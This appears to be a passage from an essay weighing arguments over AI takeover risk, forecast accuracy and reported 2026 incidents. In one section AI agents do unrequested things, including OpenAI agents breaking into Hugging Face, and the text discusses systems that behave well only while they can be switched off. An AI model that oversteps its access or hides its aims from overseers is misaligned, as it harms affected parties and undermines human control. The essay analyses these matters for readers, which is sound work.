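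Yann LeCun makes a better historical argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning, taken from a podcast interview, alongside that of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. LeCun says that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, just as spam led to spam filters. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, and he expects new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

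Developing countermeasures after the first harm works well for fraud, where the first victims lose money and everyone else learns from it. It works less well when the damage comes long before the countermeasure, as with CFCs, and it fails if the first disaster leaves no one able to respond. AI assistants used as filters would also have to be trustworthy, because they might all fail together if they had the same hidden flaw as the attackers.

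Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because perpetual motion would break a law of physics that people have tested for centuries, and nobody has found a similar law about controlling machines. His much better objection to LeCun is that people can recover from a hacked computer but not from extinction.

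Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down the arguments of guests on one podcast, then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what current systems can do, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. These guests are not a fair sample of experts, but the finding suggests that another demonstration of what models can do will persuade few people unless it is also relevant to one of those disagreements.

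### Forecasts that events have tested

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and others' forecasts of how fast AI would progress with what happened over the following 18 months. The forecasters included superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
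|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
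| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders overestimated it slightly. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Their predictions were the most accurate even though they had the largest stake, so anyone who ignored them because of that stake would have predicted the speed of progress less accurately. This record doesn't measure their judgment on safety, which nobody has been able to score in the same way.

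Other lists make the optimists look much worse. In September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five settled predictions, of which only one had come true. The failures included Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to be extreme. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to the 1950s and includes Marvin Minsky's claim in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. It collects only failures, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Both sites mainly record people who expected too much. Todd's comparison is better evidence about the recent past because it includes forecasts from several groups on the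 same measures, though it covers only a short period.

Several forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons is the recent burst of progress in mathematics.

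In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had "a real job" using AI every day. Jim said that he did, and that he was seeing no recursive self-improvement. His question was dismissive, but his experience was evidence, though more about ordinary work than about research inside AI companies. Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that the models' limited ability to learn made them less productive.

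In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that runaway improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the same chance above 50%. They agree that the gap is not huge and that either figure calls for a serious plan. By the rule used for cigarettes, a government that would act at 50% would usually have good reason to act at 20% too.

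### What faster progress leaves open

A prediction of takeover needs more than rapid progress. It can be split in two:

P(takeover) = P(AI becomes able to take over) × P(it does so, if able).

Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano also put the risk of an actual takeover in that time at roughly 10%. Very roughly, these estimates imply about a three in ten chance that such a system, if built, would take over. The breakthroughs in mathematics are evidence about whether such a system will exist soon, but they are hardly evidence about whether it would take over, which depends on what it would try to do and whether people could stop it.

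Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about that second number when they argued over how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. Their behaviour is some evidence that training can produce decent behaviour, but the evidence is weaker because a system with bad aims would also have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off.

Test scores also don't translate directly into power. As of October 2026, AI had not had large effects on total economic output or employment, which is what most forecasters had expected. This gives some support to the view that institutions will have time to adapt, though an AI system's ability to break into computers would not depend on companies reorganising first.

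In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears is about whether such an explosion is near, and he doubts that this is the right discussion to have. In September he had published a guest essay by Ramez Naam arguing that one was not imminent. Even if Naam is right about the timing, that would not show that slower progress is safe.

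### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Several times in 2026, AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Gardels wrote in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that something experts had not expected for decades, if ever, had already happened.

The incidents settle one old argument. Samuel had told Wiener that a machine's intentions came from its programmer, but nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on another company. An agent can evidently work out a harmful step while pursuing a goal it was given, as Wiener and Bostrom said it could.

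The reported incidents do not show that the AI agents wanted power for its own sake or had aims that lasted beyond the task. They also cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because companies run agents an enormous number of times and the public hears about only a few of the failures. People lost control of a group of agents for a limited time, which is far from losing control of a country, and they remained in charge afterwards.

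A sceptic can reasonably read the same events as security failures. On this reading, engineers gave agents powerful tools, a target and a badly sealed test environment, and the agents took whatever route was open. The remedy would be better security and closer monitoring, with engineers learning from each incident what to fix, which fits LeCun's argument about countermeasures. Those who fear a takeover can answer that better security stops helping once machines can break it more skilfully than people can build it.

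The incidents don't quite fit either side's view. They count against the view that AI is a tool that does only what people tell it to. But the most worrying machine Bostrom described would behave well until it was too strong to stop, and these agents got caught. That suggests they were not patiently hiding a plan, although it doesn't show whether some other system is.

### Questions to ask when experts reject a warning

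A non-expert can't repeat the white-dwarf calculation or search a company's records, but can still ask useful questions, most of which apply equally to the person giving the warning.

- Does the reply deal with how the harm would happen? Conte's remark about UFOs told nobody anything about ozone, and calling a fear science fiction tells nobody what an AI system would do.
- Would these people have said the same thing if the truth were otherwise? If so, their statement is no evidence, whether a company is denying a danger or advertising one.
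- Are they ruling out one route or every route? Rutherford was right about proton beams. Someone who explains why language models cannot do a thing may be right about language models and wrong about whatever comes next.
- Do they mean that the harm is impossible, unlikely, far off or worth risking? Fermi's "remote" meant ten per cent. Teller doubted that fallout did any harm, but he also thought the tests were worth it, and a voter can accept either claim without the other.
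- What would change their minds? Landau could name the discovery that would make nuclear energy practical. A sceptic about AI should be able to say what an agent would have to do to cause alarm, and someone who expects a takeover should be able to say what result would be reassuring.
- Can anyone check who does not depend on the field for money, data or a job? Other physicists could read the collider calculations. In the 1950s people had to get most of their fallout measurements from the agency that was testing the bombs.
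- If the rejection turns out to be wrong, how would anyone find out, and would there still be time to do something about it?
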